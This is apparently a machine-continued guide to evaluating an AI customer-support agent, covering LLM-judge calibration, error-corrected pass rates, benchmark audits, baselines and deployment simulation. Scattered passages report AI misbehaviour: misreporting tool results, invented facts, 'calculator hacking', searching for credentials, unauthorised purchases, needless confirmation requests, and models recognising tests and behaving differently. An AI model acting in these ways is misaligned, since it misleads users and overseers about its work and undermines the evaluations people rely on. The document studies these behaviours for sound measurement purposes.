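Suppose a case takes 60 minutes to build and five minutes to label, and scores vary half as much between annotators as between cases. K is then √(12 × 0.5), or about 2.4, so two or three annotators per case are enough. If building a case took no longer than labelling it, K would fall below one and the team should use a single annotator. The formula assumes a different random group of annotators for each case. If the same three people label everything, adding more cases won't remove the biases they share.

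The shop can keep the two jobs separate. Two labels for each of its 400 cases take 800 labels, plus the adjudicator's time. If the shop also wants to know how customers might react to the agent's refusals, having 15 people judge 40 replies would take another 600 labels. Those people should include some who have never worked in customer support.

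## Building graders and checking the set for errors

The boots case has an agreed label, but the shop still needs a way to apply it to every trial. If a new version attempts each of the 400 cases five times, it produces 2,000 transcripts, far more than the support staff can read. Code and language models therefore have to do most of the grading, and both make mistakes, as do the people who write the cases.

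### Which grader for which criterion

Code is fast and cheap and gives the same verdict every time, but it can only check what someone can write as an exact rule. An LLM judge copes with varied wording, but its verdicts can change from one run to the next. Experts are the most trustworthy on matters of judgement and by far the slowest. Anthropic recommends code wherever it will do the job, an LLM judge where it won't, and people mainly to check the other graders. For the boots, the team might divide the work like this:

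| Criterion | Grader | Method |
|---|---|---|
| No refund exists at the end | Code | Query the refund table |
| The agent never calls the refund tool | Code | Search the tool calls in the transcript |
| No change to the order without a one-time code | Code | Look for a successful code check before the first change |
| The reply gives the 30-day limit as the reason | LLM judge | Compare the agent's messages with the policy clause |
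| The agent doesn't promise a refund | LLM judge | Read all the agent's messages |
| The customer agreed to any exchange | LLM judge and code | Find her consent, then match it to the exchange record |
| The reply is under 120 words (a preference) | Code | Count the words |
| The refusal is warm enough (no pass or fail) | People | Rate a small sample |

Searching the reply for "30 days" couldn't replace the judge in the fourth row, because it would pass "you're still within 30 days, but I can't help".

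An LLM judge does better with a narrow task. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each quality and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. The shop should have a person grade the unknowns. If it dropped them, the pass rate would cover only the replies that are easy to grade.

Errors also add up across criteria. If a trial must pass three judges, and each independently passes 95% of acceptable replies, an acceptable trial passes all three only 86% of the time. The team should therefore check the combined verdict as well as each judge's.

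### Calibrating a judge on human labels

To calibrate a judge, the team compares its verdicts with human labels and rewords the judge's prompt until the two agree well enough. OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) recommends using about 20% of the labels for worked examples in the judge's prompt and 40% for tuning the prompt, then holding out the other 40% for one final test, as model builders do with test data.

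Suppose the shop's experts have labelled 250 refusals according to whether the reply gives the correct reason. The team takes examples for the judge's prompt from 50 of them. It runs the judge on another 100, reads every case where the judge and the experts disagree, rewords the prompt and repeats. Then it runs the judge once on the last 100. If the team dislikes the result and changes the prompt again, those 100 have become tuning data, and the team needs new labels for a fair test.

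Plain accuracy, like raw agreement between annotators, can look high simply because failures are rare, so the team needs two separate rates. Sensitivity is the share of acceptable replies that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of unacceptable replies that it fails. (OpenAI's guide counts a caught failure as a "true positive", which reverses the two names, so it's worth checking which convention a tool uses.)

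ai-evals-course's *Validate Evaluator*, a short procedure for practitioners, asks for about 100 labelled traces per type of failure, half of them passes and half failures. Both rates should exceed 90% on the tuning labels before the final test. The even split is deliberate, since 100 random replies might contain only five bad ones.

The final test is still a rough measurement. Suppose the shop's last 100 labels are 60 good replies and 40 bad ones. The judge passes 57 of the good ones, a sensitivity of 95%, and fails 32 of the bad ones, a specificity of 80%. With only 40 bad replies, the 95% confidence interval for the specificity runs from about 65% to 90%.

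### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The shop now runs this judge on 400 new refusals, and it passes 360 of them, or 90%. Call the true pass rate θ. The judge passes most of the good replies and some of the bad ones:

observed = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

observed = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives the correction:

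θ = (observed + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, this is (0.90 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.70/0.75, or 93.3%. Swapping the two rates would give 113%, an obvious error because the result can't exceed 100%. Rogan and Gladen introduced the formula in 1978 for disease screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

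About 373 of the 400 replies are good. The judge wrongly fails about 19 of those and wrongly passes about five of the roughly 27 bad ones. Nearly half of the 40 failures it reports are therefore good replies, and a developer who tried to fix all 40 would spend much of the week on replies that don't need fixing.

With these two rates, the judge's figure is too low when the true pass rate is above 80% and too high when it is below. Measured changes are also smaller than real ones. Because the true rate is multiplied by 0.75, a real fall of four percentage points shows up as three.

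### How much uncertainty the correction adds

The corrected figure depends on three measured rates, and each could be off. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ² s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁]/(s₁ + s₀ − 1)²

Here p is the observed pass rate on n replies, s₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ good replies, and s₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ bad ones. For the shop, the three terms in the brackets are 0.000225, 0.000018 and 0.000690. Dividing their sum by 0.75² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 85% to 100%. Treating the judge as perfect would give a narrower interval, 87% to 93%, but it would not contain the corrected estimate.

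Most of the uncertainty comes from the sensitivity, because nearly all the replies are good. Judging 4,000 replies instead of 400 would reduce the standard error only to 3.6 points. Lee and colleagues suggest choosing the mix of labels to suit the case, which here means about 82 good replies and 18 bad ones, with a standard error of 3.7 points. But 18 bad replies are very few for testing whether the judge catches bad replies, so the shop has good reason to keep the more even split.

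The team might get a more precise estimate without the correction. If the experts labelled 100 random refusals and the team ignored the judge, the standard error would be about 2.5 points. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that, when the true pass rate is 95%, a judge has to be right about 96% of the time on both good and bad replies before the corrected estimate is more precise than one taken directly from the same number of human labels.

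Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Votes between two answers are hard to predict. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's choices matched people's in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons. It is much clearer whether a reply gives the right reason for a refusal, so a judge could do considerably better at the shop.

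### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, combines a few human labels with many judge verdicts. It takes the judge's pass rate on a large sample and adjusts it by the average gap between people and judge on a small random sample that both have graded:

estimate = judge's rate (large sample) + people's rate (small sample) − judge's rate (small sample)

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and gives the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

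estimate = people's rate (small sample) + λ × [judge's rate (large sample) − judge's rate (small sample)]

Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The team estimates the λ that minimises the variance. This λ is larger when the judge's verdicts follow people's more closely.

Suppose the judge passes 90% of 2,000 random refusals. Experts label another 200 random refusals and pass 190 of them. The judge passes 180 of those 190 and two of the other ten, so its pass rate on this smaller sample is 91%. The best λ is about 0.4.

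| Method | Estimated pass rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 90.0% | 0.7 points, but biased |
| People alone | 95.0% | 1.5 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 93.7% | 2.5 points |
| Plain PPI | 94.0% | 1.8 points |
| PPI++ | 94.6% | 1.3 points |

PPI++ is about as precise here as 280 human labels alone, so using the judge saves the experts about 80 labels. Plain PPI does worse than the human labels alone because it gives the judge's labels too much weight. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples plain PPI always has a smaller variance than the sensitivity and specificity correction. It also shows that, for pass-or-fail labels, PPI++ with the best λ reaches the lowest variance possible without extra assumptions.

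Labelling a very small share of answers can still help when the aim is to rank models. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) reports that with 5% of answers labelled, PPI's ranking had a correlation of 0.77 with the true ranking on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, though the interval was wide (0.45 to 0.89).

PPI requires the labelled sample to resemble the large one. The shop's calibration set doesn't, because the team added extra bad replies to it. People passed 60% of that set and the judge passed 65%, so plain PPI would subtract 5 points from the observed 90% and give 85%, which is further from the truth. Lee and colleagues show that the older formula still works with this kind of mismatch, provided the judge's error rates on good and bad replies stay the same. The shop can use that formula with its balanced labels and PPI++ with labels from a random sample.

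The reviewers also shouldn't choose what to label next based on what they have seen so far. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most PPI methods for testing AI assume a fixed sampling scheme, although newer ones relax this assumption.

### Why a new version needs new labels

A judge's error rates can change when the agent changes, so rates measured on one version may not be valid for the next. Suppose the new version writes longer refusals, and the judge passes only 90% of the good ones instead of 95%. If the true pass rate stays at 93.3%, the observed rate falls to 85.3%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 87.1%. The shop would see a false regression of six points.

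*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse case in real data. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts as judge put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

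The judge was very poor at this task. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for Qwen and only 1.09 for Gemma, where guessing gives 1. A judge as good as the shop's would cause smaller errors. But on maths questions, the shared correction still produced a gap of 8.9 points between two nearly tied models, even though the judge was better there and its error rates for the two models were not clearly different.

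Because of these failures, Fiedler advises that a report should state whether the score is raw or corrected, which labels the correction used, and what the interval covers. It should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each version, with intervals. If the judge is weak, or its error rates differ between versions, the team should make a weaker claim rather than try several estimators and pick the one with the most favourable result.

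### Testing cases with known answers

All of this assumes that the case itself is sound. The cheapest way to find out is to grade answers whose verdict the team already knows. The reference solution should pass. A few deliberately bad answers should fail, and it helps if each one breaks a single criterion, because a wrong pass then points straight to the faulty grader:

| Deliberately bad answer | Check that should fail it |
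|---|---|
| The agent sends an empty reply | Correct reason |
| It refuses because the boots are brown | Correct reason |
| It refuses but promises a refund next week | No promise |
| It pays the refund, then writes a refusal | Refund table |
| It arranges an agreed exchange without a one-time code | Order rule |

The empty reply is easy to forget, and it passes the database check because the database contains no refund. τ-bench once counted empty responses as successes, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, written by the team that runs a leaderboard for agents.

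ProgramBench, a Meta benchmark in which agents rebuild a program they can run but not read, has a two-way check of this kind. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, every test must pass on the original program and fail on a dummy. But a dummy is easy to reject, so the shop will learn more from near misses such as the promised refund.

The next cases to check are those that no version passes. Anthropic says that with leading models, a pass rate of zero over many trials usually means the case is broken. The number of trials matters because an agent with a 5% chance of passing each trial would fail ten in a row 60% of the time, but 100 in a row less than 1% of the time.

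Some broken cases reward the wrong agents. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found tasks where the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader required agents to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them. The shop could easily make the same mistake at its $200 limit if its grader required a manager's approval for a refund of exactly $200.

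### The flawed tests in SWE-bench

A set still needs later audits even if it was carefully reviewed when it was built. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 coding problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its own repair satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI chose the 500 problems in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three experts had reviewed each candidate.

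In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a new audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they flagged. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features, including one case where the description covered a single issue but the tests covered three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

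The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with, where broken tests are concentrated. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. If none of them were solvable, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark, partly for this reason and partly because models had seen some of the solutions in training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

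Later in 2026 it withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews then examined those:

- AI agents with access to the code ran tests and investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the set.
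- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Both reviews started from the same filter, so neither examined the other 445 tasks closely, and the true figure could be higher. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the full set, which estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. This lower range covers a narrower category, because a solvable task can still have tests that accept bad work.

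The four types of flaw that OpenAI found carry over easily to the shop:

| Flaw | What it would look like at the shop | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The grader requires the words "30-day limit" | Too low |
| Underspecified request | The grader expects an offer of store credit that no instruction mentions | Too low |
| Tests that check too little | The grader reads the refund table but ignores promises | Too high |
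| Misleading request | The agent's instructions allow 60 days and the case expects 30 | Usually too low |

The engineers and the AI agents differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, although only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so they must have passed some broken ones. Tests that check too little help to explain this, and copying may be another reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' histories.

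### How CORE-Bench went from 42% to 95%

About two-thirds of the rise in Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench came from changing the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The model scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the leaderboard team's standard scaffold, and 78%, still with the original grading, in a scaffold built on Claude Code. The rest of the rise came from fixing the cases.

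The same change of scaffold didn't help every model. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the older Opus 4.1 scored 51% with CORE-Agent and 42% with Claude Code. The shop's agent also combines a model with software, so testing a new model in the old software may be a poor measure of how well the model could do.

The grading faults affected nine tasks. The benchmark's builders had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a range predicted from those runs. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range shrank to that number, and a harmless difference in rounding counted as an error. Other tasks had more than one valid reading. The leaderboard team accepted the model's answers on eight tasks and removed the ninth because its data was no longer online.

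Nobody had noticed these faults when the best agents scored about 20%, because those agents rarely got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form. As the shop's agent improves, grader errors will likewise account for a growing share of its remaining failures.

### Reading transcripts

Someone has to read the transcript to tell whether a failure is the agent's fault. Anthropic reads transcripts regularly and doesn't take a score at face value until someone has done so. It holds that a failure should seem fair, with a clear mistake by the agent. If the boots case fails because the agent wrote "a month" instead of "30 days", the team should change the grader.

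Reading only the failures biases scores, mostly upward, because nobody is looking for bad work that passed. The audit of SWE-bench Verified began with problems that a model kept failing, and the CORE-Bench regrading changed grades from wrong to right. The shop should also read a random sample of passes. If a sample of 60 contains no mistakes, the share of wrong passes could still be as high as 5%, by the rule of three.

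When the team finds broken cases, it should record them and regrade the approved version too. Otherwise a repaired case could look like an improvement in the agent. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) recommends that public benchmarks publish their audit results along with a second score on any cleaner subset. The shop can do the same with little extra work. Suppose the agent passes 354 of the 400 cases, and an audit finds 12 broken ones, including two that the agent passed. The shop would report the original score of 88.5% and a second score of 90.7% (352/388) on the sound cases.

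## Recording how the agent behaves now

Once the shop has repaired its 12 broken cases, the approved agent passes 360 of the 400, or 90%. A new version could match that score while sending twice as many customers to human staff or taking three times as long to reply. The golden set has no criteria for these behaviours because they often have no single right answer. The baseline should still record them so that the shop can tell later whether they have changed.

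### What the baseline contains

Pass rates come from trials on the golden set. Most of the other figures come from traces of live sessions, and code can count many of them without knowing what the agent should have done:

| Measure | Approved version | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Refunds 97%, tracking 98%, account changes 94%, suspected fraud 71% | Golden set |
| Refusals | 9% of refund requests | Live traces |
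| Escalations to staff | 6% of sessions | Live traces |
| Forbidden actions | 3% of late refund requests granted; two order changes a week without a code | Live traces |
| Tool use | 2.8 calls per session, and how often the agent uses each tool | Live traces |
| Turns | Median 4, 95th percentile 11 | Live traces |
| Cost per session | Median 4 cents, 95th percentile 21 cents | Live traces |
| Time to reply | Median 6 seconds, 95th percentile 31 seconds | Live traces |

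A refusal rate is neither good nor bad on its own, but it can expose a problem before anyone has labelled a trace. Customers make about 5,000 refund requests a week, and the approved agent correctly refuses 388 late ones. If a new version refused only 250 requests (5%), it would almost certainly be granting more late refunds, unless fewer customers were asking late.

### Which version the figures describe

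These figures describe one combination of model, prompt, tools and settings. The model's public name may not be enough to identify it. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna under the same names, while the July versions remained in use in some of its products. Its system card distinguishes them by month. A shop that recorded only "GPT-5.6 Sol" couldn't tell later which version it had measured.

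The prompt can matter as much as the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which agents using workplace software could accidentally cause harm, such as by making an unauthorised purchase. GPT-5.6 Sol caused such harm in 18.8% of trials, but in only 8.0% when its instructions included a policy on when to ask for confirmation.

The shop should therefore save the model's dated identifier, the full prompt, the tool descriptions and software versions, and settings such as temperature, reasoning effort and the turn limit. It should also record the versions of the policy, the golden set, the simulated customer and every grader, including the model and prompt used by each LLM judge.

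The shop should keep the transcripts too. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier system cards generally aren't comparable with new ones, because graders and datasets change. With the old transcripts, the shop can apply a new grader to the approved version's work even after the supplier has withdrawn the model.

### Why an average isn't enough

The team should save the whole distribution of turns per session, because an average can hide a serious problem. Suppose sessions with the approved version take five turns on average, and nearly all take between four and six. A new version finishes 95% of sessions in four turns but loops for 24 turns in the other 5%. Its average is also five (0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 24), yet 500 customers a week now have a much worse experience. The median and 95th percentile help, but the 95th percentile could miss the long sessions here because they make up exactly 5%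 of the total.

Each figure, including the percentiles, also needs an interval. In a sample of 200 sessions, only ten lie above the 95th percentile, so a few unusually slow ones can shift it a lot. Cost and time to reply tend to be especially uneven across sessions, because one stuck session can use as many tool calls as dozens of ordinary ones.

### Rerunning an unchanged agent

The simplest way to learn how much an agent's scores normally vary is to run it again without changing anything. If case i has a probability pᵢ of passing on each trial, and the trials are independent, the standard deviation of the score on n cases is

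SD = √[Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/n

Cases that always pass or always fail don't add to the variation in the average score between runs. Suppose 300 of the shop's cases always pass, 20 never do, and 80 each pass three times out of four. The average score is 90%, and its standard deviation is √(80 × 0.75 × 0.25)/400, or about 1.0 percentage point. Two runs of the same agent could easily score 89% and 91%.

The usual standard error, √(0.9 × 0.1/400), is 1.5 points. It is larger because it describes how much the score would vary if the team drew a new set of cases each time. The smaller figure applies when the same agent repeats the same 400 cases.

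The team can estimate the true probabilities by running every case several times. With k trials per case, it replaces pᵢ with the observed pass rate and multiplies each term by k/(k − 1), because using the observed rates alone would underestimate the variation. For example, a case that passes three trials out of five contributes 1.25 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.30. With five runs of the whole set, this estimate is much steadier than one based on the spread of the five overall scores.

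The spread of the overall scores is still worth checking, because it can reveal disturbances that affect many cases at once, such as a slow payment tool or an unannounced change by the model's supplier. The team should therefore schedule the runs at different hours and on different days. If the scores vary much more than the formula predicts, the trials aren't independent and the team should look for a shared cause.

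Some of the variation may come from the graders. The team can measure this by grading the same transcripts twice. If an LLM judge changes its verdict on 3% of them, rewording its instructions may improve the baseline more than running more trials would.

### Simulating a deployment

Live traces show how often the approved version misbehaves, but not how often a new one will. Deployment simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues used to predict behaviour after release, estimates this from old conversations:

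1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations. Keep everything up to each message and remove what followed.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and write a grader for any that matter.
4. Fix the graders, then use the rate of each behaviour as a forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on live conversations and compare the rates.

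Few tests include the last step, which can reveal that a forecast was wrong. Williams and colleagues applied the method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviours, including harassment and false claims about what a tool had returned.

OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 for forecasts of how often behaviours occur. If a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Forecasts and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some behaviours were hundreds of times more common than others, so merely knowing which ones were common would produce a high correlation.

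Predicting the direction of a change is harder. The simulation was right about 92% of the larger changes in disallowed content, but this is only 12 of 13 comparisons. OpenAI's older test, built from past troublesome prompts, was right about seven (54%). Three of its six misses were ties on extremist content, where it recorded no failures by either model. The gap narrows when smaller changes are included, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 comparisons and the older test in 16.

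### Comparison with the previous version's rates

The cheapest forecast is that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat it for GPT-5.4, and overall it didn't. They scored each forecast with

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]/N

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of replies, out of N, that showed the behaviour. A lower loss is better. The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was lower). A few of the forecasts show why:

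| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misreporting tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Common behaviours dominate the average. The simulation did very well on tool results and very badly on invented facts, and the two nearly cancel out. Without invented facts, it would have beaten the old rate on average. By a simpler measure, the ratio between forecast and live rate, the simulation was closer than the old rate for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. A team that expects little change can therefore use its existing baseline as the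 forecast. The simulation is more useful when something has changed a lot, but the team can't know that in advance.

OpenAI's summary says that the researchers registered the GPT-5.4 predictions in advance. They registered one set before release, then improved the simulation and filed new predictions on 20 April 2026, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final results also include later corrections. One fixed a copying error that had given GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The error had made the simulation look better on average than the previous rates. The shop should use software to copy baseline figures, because a single mistyped number can reverse a conclusion.

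### The calculator error

In calculator hacking, a model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but live traffic had 35.2, about 21 times as many.

To find the cause of errors like this, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own live conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any gap beyond chance had to come from the simulation's environment. The environment was the main source of the largest errors, apparently including the one on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the software that generated the replies, which differed from ChatGPT's and which they have since fixed. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

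The shop should run the same check before it trusts a simulation. If the approved agent promises late refunds in 3% of live requests but only 1% of simulated ones, the shop needs to fix the simulation before using it to evaluate a new version.

The method did better at discovering calculator hacking than at predicting its rate. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of simulated replies would have revealed it before that model's release. This is only one fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence that the search would find others. OpenAI also says its simulations can't measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The shop's limit is much higher, because if it simulates 10,000 replies and finds no failures of a given kind, the true rate could still be 0.03%, or about one in 3,300.

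Simulating one reply at a time may also miss failures that only show up over a long session, although adding more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts how limited internal use of a model that works for long periods revealed failures that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access and later added monitoring of whole sessions. For a support agent that can issue refunds, the shop should simulate next replies in bulk and also run a smaller number of complete sessions.

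A company that has no live traffic yet could start with public conversations. Williams and colleagues made forecasts from 100,000 ChatGPT conversations in WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing. The company would still learn more from its own first few weeks of sessions.

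### How realistic simulated tools became

ChatGPT conversations need relatively few tools, so for a harder test Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent. A language model simulated the tool results. The researchers then gave a second model the start of a session with two possible endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one.

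The judge picked the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no extra information. The figure rose to 49.5% when the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. A figure of 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell the two endings apart. A shop already has most of this information in its traces and its order database.

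Simulations that look realistic may still give inaccurate rates of misbehaviour. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own Codex traffic, OpenAI described the simulated rates as "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The judge was also only one model, and another might detect more. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used a newer judge model and reports that simulated endings won 42.6% of the time. Because both the agent and the judge had changed, either could have caused the drop.

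By then OpenAI had also improved the comparison by running both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, through the same 54,218 simulated tasks, instead of comparing a simulated new model with a live old one. Faults in the environment then affect both models and should partly cancel out. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's, a fall of 53%. With so few cases, the plausible range for the fall is roughly 30% to 70%. The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, even though flags fell overall, so a baseline should list each behaviour separately.

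### When a model recognises a test

A baseline from the golden set is misleading if the agent behaves better in tests than with customers. Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests were to GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Measure | Live traffic | Simulated traffic | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classifies the session as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
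| The model's reasoning says that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model's reasoning mentions grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The top row shows only that the model could recognise a test when asked. During the session, it may not have been thinking about whether it was being tested. But OpenAI noted in a March 2026 post that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

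Simulated traffic may become easier for models to recognise. In the simulated Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra may be more suspicious in general, or it may have noticed flaws in the simulation. We can't tell which without live sessions from Astra. Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags than Sol when OpenAI left out every task where either model had shown awareness, but models may also be aware without writing it down. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

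The shop can check its golden set by mixing 100 transcripts from it with 100 live traces, removing obvious labels, and asking a language model to identify which are which. It should also compare how often the agent performs the same behaviour in trials and in live sessions. If the agent asks for a one-time code in 99.9% of trials but only 97% of comparable live sessions, the golden set overstates how reliably the agent asks for the code, whether or not the agent has noticed the test.

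### Why one week isn't enough

Williams and colleagues tracked behaviours from week to week and found that rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. This was true of the typical behaviour, but for the quarter of behaviours that varied most, the change between models was larger.

Some of the variation within a deployment may not have been normal, because OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments while the models were in use, and users' requests may also have changed. The finding still shows that a single week can be a poor record of a deployed agent's behaviour, but it doesn't show how much an unchanged agent varies.

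The shop can see the effect in its escalation rate. Suppose the agent stays the same for six weeks and passes 5.1%, 6.4%, 5.7%, 7.0%, 5.5% and 6.3% of sessions to staff. The average is 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.69 points. With 10,000 independent sessions a week, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.24 points, so something else must also vary from week to week, such as the mix of requests.

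A team that recorded only the fourth week would have a baseline of 7.0%, with a 95% interval of 6.5% to 7.5%. The next week's 5.5% would look like a clear change in an agent that nobody had touched. With m weeks of data, the range for the next week is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/m)

where s is the standard deviation of the weekly rates and t comes from Student's t-distribution (2.57 for six weeks). This gives 4.1% to 7.9%. The range is wide because six weeks aren't many, and it assumes that the next week will resemble them. A sale or the Christmas rush may need a baseline of its own.

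The team should freeze the prompt and tools during these weeks if it can, and log the date of any change. It should also keep the weekly figures for each slice, so it can tell whether the agent changed or customers asked for different things. The latest conversations are probably the best starting point for simulating a new version, since Williams and colleagues' results suggest that using recent traffic would have reduced their errors.

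### Composite stability scores

With so many figures to watch, a single number is tempting. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes the Agent Stability Index for systems in which several agents work together. It combines 12 measures, each scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable:

| Group | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of responses | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent requests |
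| Tool use | 0.25 | Which tools the agents call, and in what order |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | How often the agents agree |
| Behavioural limits | 0.20 | Length of answers, new kinds of error, human interventions |

The index treats the first 20 interactions as the baseline and reports drift when the score stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. Twenty interactions make a very small baseline. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, a success rate measured on 20 attempts has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

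All the evidence for the index comes from simulation. Rath modelled 847 workflows and set the correct answers through the simulation's own parameters. The task success rate was 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifting ones, a relative fall of 42%. These numbers reflect the model's assumptions, and they don't show that the success rate of deployed agents falls this much or that the index would detect such a fall. The comparison is also partly circular. Drifting systems needed about three times as many human interventions, but human interventions are already part of the index used to classify them as drifting.

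The weights create a more practical problem. The three measures in each group count equally, so human interventions get a third of the 0.20 weight for behavioural limits, or about 0.07. If this measure fell from 1 to 0 while the others stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.93. Even if the whole group fell to 0, the index would be 0.80, which is above the threshold for drift. At the shop, the agent could start making new and serious errors in every session without setting off an alarm.

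The index also measures stability rather than correctness. An agent that wrongly grants 3% of late refunds every week looks stable, and fixing the fault makes it look less stable. Some of the index's components are still useful on their own. The shop could use the comparison of how often agents call each tool, and set a separate limit for every action that can cost a customer money.

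## Deciding whether a new version is worse

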